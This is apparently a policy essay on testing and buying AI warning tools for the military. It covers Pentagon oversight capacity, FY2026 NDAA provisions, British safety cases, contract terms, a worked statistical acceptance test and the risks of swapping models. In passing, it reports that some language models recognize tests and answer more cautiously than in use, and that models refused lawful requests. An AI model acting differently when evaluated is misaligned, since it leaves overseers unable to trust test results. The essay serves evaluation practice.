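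The Pentagon's AI office has a division for responsible AI, whose tasks include building trust through testing and monitoring. The division had filled three of its 10 authorized posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the department counted 378 uses of AI at that time. Individual services and agencies do most of the implementation and may still test their systems, but the small size of the central division makes it less likely that they all test to the same standard.

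### What Congress has asked for

Section 1533 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 orders the Pentagon to set up a team to write one department-wide framework for assessing AI models. The framework must include performance standards and cover procurement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives June 2027 as the deadline for the framework, and AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) gives 2028 for the assessment of major systems. If the Pentagon meets its own 30-day target, it will have replaced its current models several times by then, so a one-time assessment of each system would soon be out of date.

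The same act requires the defense secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to do its job. It also requires intelligence agencies to track the performance of the AI they buy and to develop testing standards for widely available models such as ChatGPT, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*. The requirements for intelligence agencies may matter more in a war room than the Pentagon's framework, since those agencies supply many of the warnings leaders receive.

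Proposals for the 2027 act would increase oversight of military AI but also speed its adoption. A House Armed Services Committee text would create a program for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying models rapidly.

### The British alternative

Britain relies less on a central testing office and more on the people responsible for a system to make the case for it. JSP 936, a 2024 directive, requires defense organizations to appoint senior officers who answer for responsible AI. In British practice, equipment whose failure could kill also needs a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A safety case would suit a warning tool because whoever writes it has to name the use and the environment.

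But people can write a safety case without believing they might find a danger. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the Ministry of Defence and its contractors had prepared the aircraft's safety case badly, partly because they assumed an aircraft with a long record of service was safe anyway. Britain then created an independent regulator for military aviation. A safety case for an AI system would need a similar outside check, particularly if the system was already popular.

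### What a contract should contain

The terms below are for a tool that warns of a ground attack.

| Term | Example | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Defined task and conditions | Forecast whether listed units will cross a named border within 72 hours, using three listed data feeds | Staff use the tool in another region, or to judge intentions |
| Error rates and calibration data | Report false alarms, missed attacks, and how often forecasts at each stated probability came true | A single accuracy figure hides the missed attacks |
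| Outside testing | A government team chooses the test cases and keeps them secret | The vendor tunes the tool to the cases |
| Tests with real staffs | Working staffs make decisions with and without the tool | The model does well, but people follow its errors |
| Access to logs | The buyer keeps every input, output, model version and user action | Investigators can't tell why a warning failed |
| Notice and retesting | The vendor announces each update, and the buyer tests it before use | The test record is for software that nobody runs any more |
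| Withdrawal criteria | The buyer suspends the tool after an agreed number of errors | Staff keep a failing tool because they depend on it |

The task is hardest to define for language models, because people can ask them almost anything. Probasco and colleagues warn that operators will use an all-purpose "battle buddy" for tasks that no one has tested. They also cite research showing that few tactical or operational models, apart from those based on physics, have been adequately validated. A contract could require the display to list the tested tasks and mark answers on any other task as untested. Users would then see a summary of the test record, with the software version, the test date and the number of errors of each kind.

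Outside testers should also control the condition of the data, which the leading vendor in the Nellis sprint had cleaned for itself.

Vendors will charge for these terms, and some have drawbacks. Logs would reveal what a government's leaders asked during a crisis, so the buyer should keep the logs and decide what the vendor may see. Retesting could delay an urgent security fix, so the contract could allow the fix once the tool passes a short, fixed set of cases, provided the tool carries a warning until the full test is complete.

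### An acceptance test for a warning tool

Suppose government testers assemble 600 independent case files that the vendor has never seen, 500 in which no attack followed and 100 in which one did. Most of the attack files would be simulated because real attacks are too rare. The contract requires a false-alarm rate below 2 percent and a detection rate above 80 percent, each with 95 percent confidence.

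To set the pass marks, the testers work out how few errors a tool exactly at those limits would make by luck less than 5 percent of the time. The answer is at most 4 false alarms and 13 missed attacks. The false-alarm mark would affect good and bad tools as follows:

| True false-alarm rate | Chance of 4 or fewer false alarms in 500 files |
|---|---|
| 2 percent | 3 percent |
| 1 percent | 44 percent |
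| 0.5 percent | 89 percent |

The test rejects nearly all tools with an error rate just over the limit, but it also rejects most tools with half the permitted rate, and a vendor could fairly complain about that. Buyers who want a test that is both strict and fair have to pay for more cases. With 2,000 files instead of 500, the testers could allow 29 false alarms, and a tool with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would pass about 98 percent of the time.

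Suppose the tool passes its test with 3 false alarms and 92 attacks detected. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 before any alarm, an alarm raises it to about 13 percent. But a tool with a true false-alarm rate of 1.5 percent could also have given only 3 false alarms in the test. An alarm from that tool would raise the chance to only about 6 percent, so the user should see both figures.

The second stage tests people with the tool. Ten staffs judge 200 files between them, and each file goes to one staff with the tool and one without it. The testers include 40 files that the tool gets wrong, which they found by running it on many more cases.

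| | Correct decisions without the tool | Correct decisions with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool is right (160 files) | 114 | 138 |
| Tool is wrong (40 files) | 26 | 18 |
| All files | 140 | 156 |

The staffs do better overall with the tool but worse when it is wrong. The tool's errors are much more common in this sample than in ordinary use, so the totals need adjusting. If the tool is normally wrong on 2 files in 100, it prevents 14.7 mistakes per 100 decisions and causes 0.4. It therefore does more good than harm unless the mistakes it causes are more than about 37 times as harmful as the ones it prevents. They probably aren't when the decision is whether to recall staff from leave, but they could be when it is whether to strike first. The buyer should therefore approve the tool only for named decisions.

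A language model's training data may include accounts of the archived wars, in which case its answers partly reproduce known outcomes. Simulated attacks avoid that problem, but the simulated enemy does only what its designers thought of. Passing on either kind of file would not show how often the tool would give false alarms in a real crisis, or how well it would judge intentions.

The tool may also behave differently during testing, because some language models can recognize a test and may then answer more cautiously than they would in use. Human crews can also pick up on clues. In the Navy's sea trials of the Vincennes' combat system, according to Ding, crews could predict roughly when and from where mock threats would come, partly because other aircraft left the area first. A partial remedy is to run the tool on live data for several months, hide its output from the staff, and score it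 afterward. The model would then have fewer clues that it is being tested, but a quiet period would still contain no attacks.

### When the model changes

A test record applies only to one version of one model, and a government can lose access to that model for reasons unrelated to its performance. The Pentagon's 2026 strategy required officials to put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services. Anthropic refused the wording in February because it wanted to keep its bans on using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. These details come from a federal appeals court's opinion, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026)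 summarizes.

Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic, though neither was judging the accuracy of Claude's advice. In August a federal judge in California called the label "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 the appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of the company (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). One judge dissented, and Anthropic was considering its options (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

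The Pentagon has other suppliers. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes plans to put Grok on the Pentagon's classified networks. The public record doesn't make clear which model took over which of Claude's tasks, or how anyone compared the models.

Officers shouldn't transfer their trust in one model to any replacement. Some models in the CSIS nuclear benchmark were far more consistent than others, so a staff used to a consistent model might ask its replacement a question only once and treat the answer as settled. The buyer can also change the model without changing what officers see on the screen.

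Replacing a model with a more accurate one can at first increase the number of errors that staff miss. Suppose the old model is wrong 10 times in 100, and the staff catch 7 of those errors because they have learned where it fails. The new model is wrong only 6 times in 100, but in unfamiliar ways, so the staff catch 2 and miss 4, one more than before. The number they miss should fall again as they gain experience with the new model, unless another one replaces it 30 days later.

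Changing the contract terms doesn't determine how a model will behave, either. A vendor can accept "any lawful use" and still supply a model that refuses some lawful requests, as several models did when Touchent asked them directly about nuclear strikes. The Pentagon has good reason to find out about such refusals before a crisis, and it can do so only by testing.

Buyers could reduce the danger by running the old and new models side by side and showing staff the cases on which they disagree. They could also keep a second supplier's model tested and ready. An order to remove a product within 180 days leaves time for such a comparison, but an outage or a failed update during a crisis would not. If no tested replacement exists, staff should work without the tool until one does.
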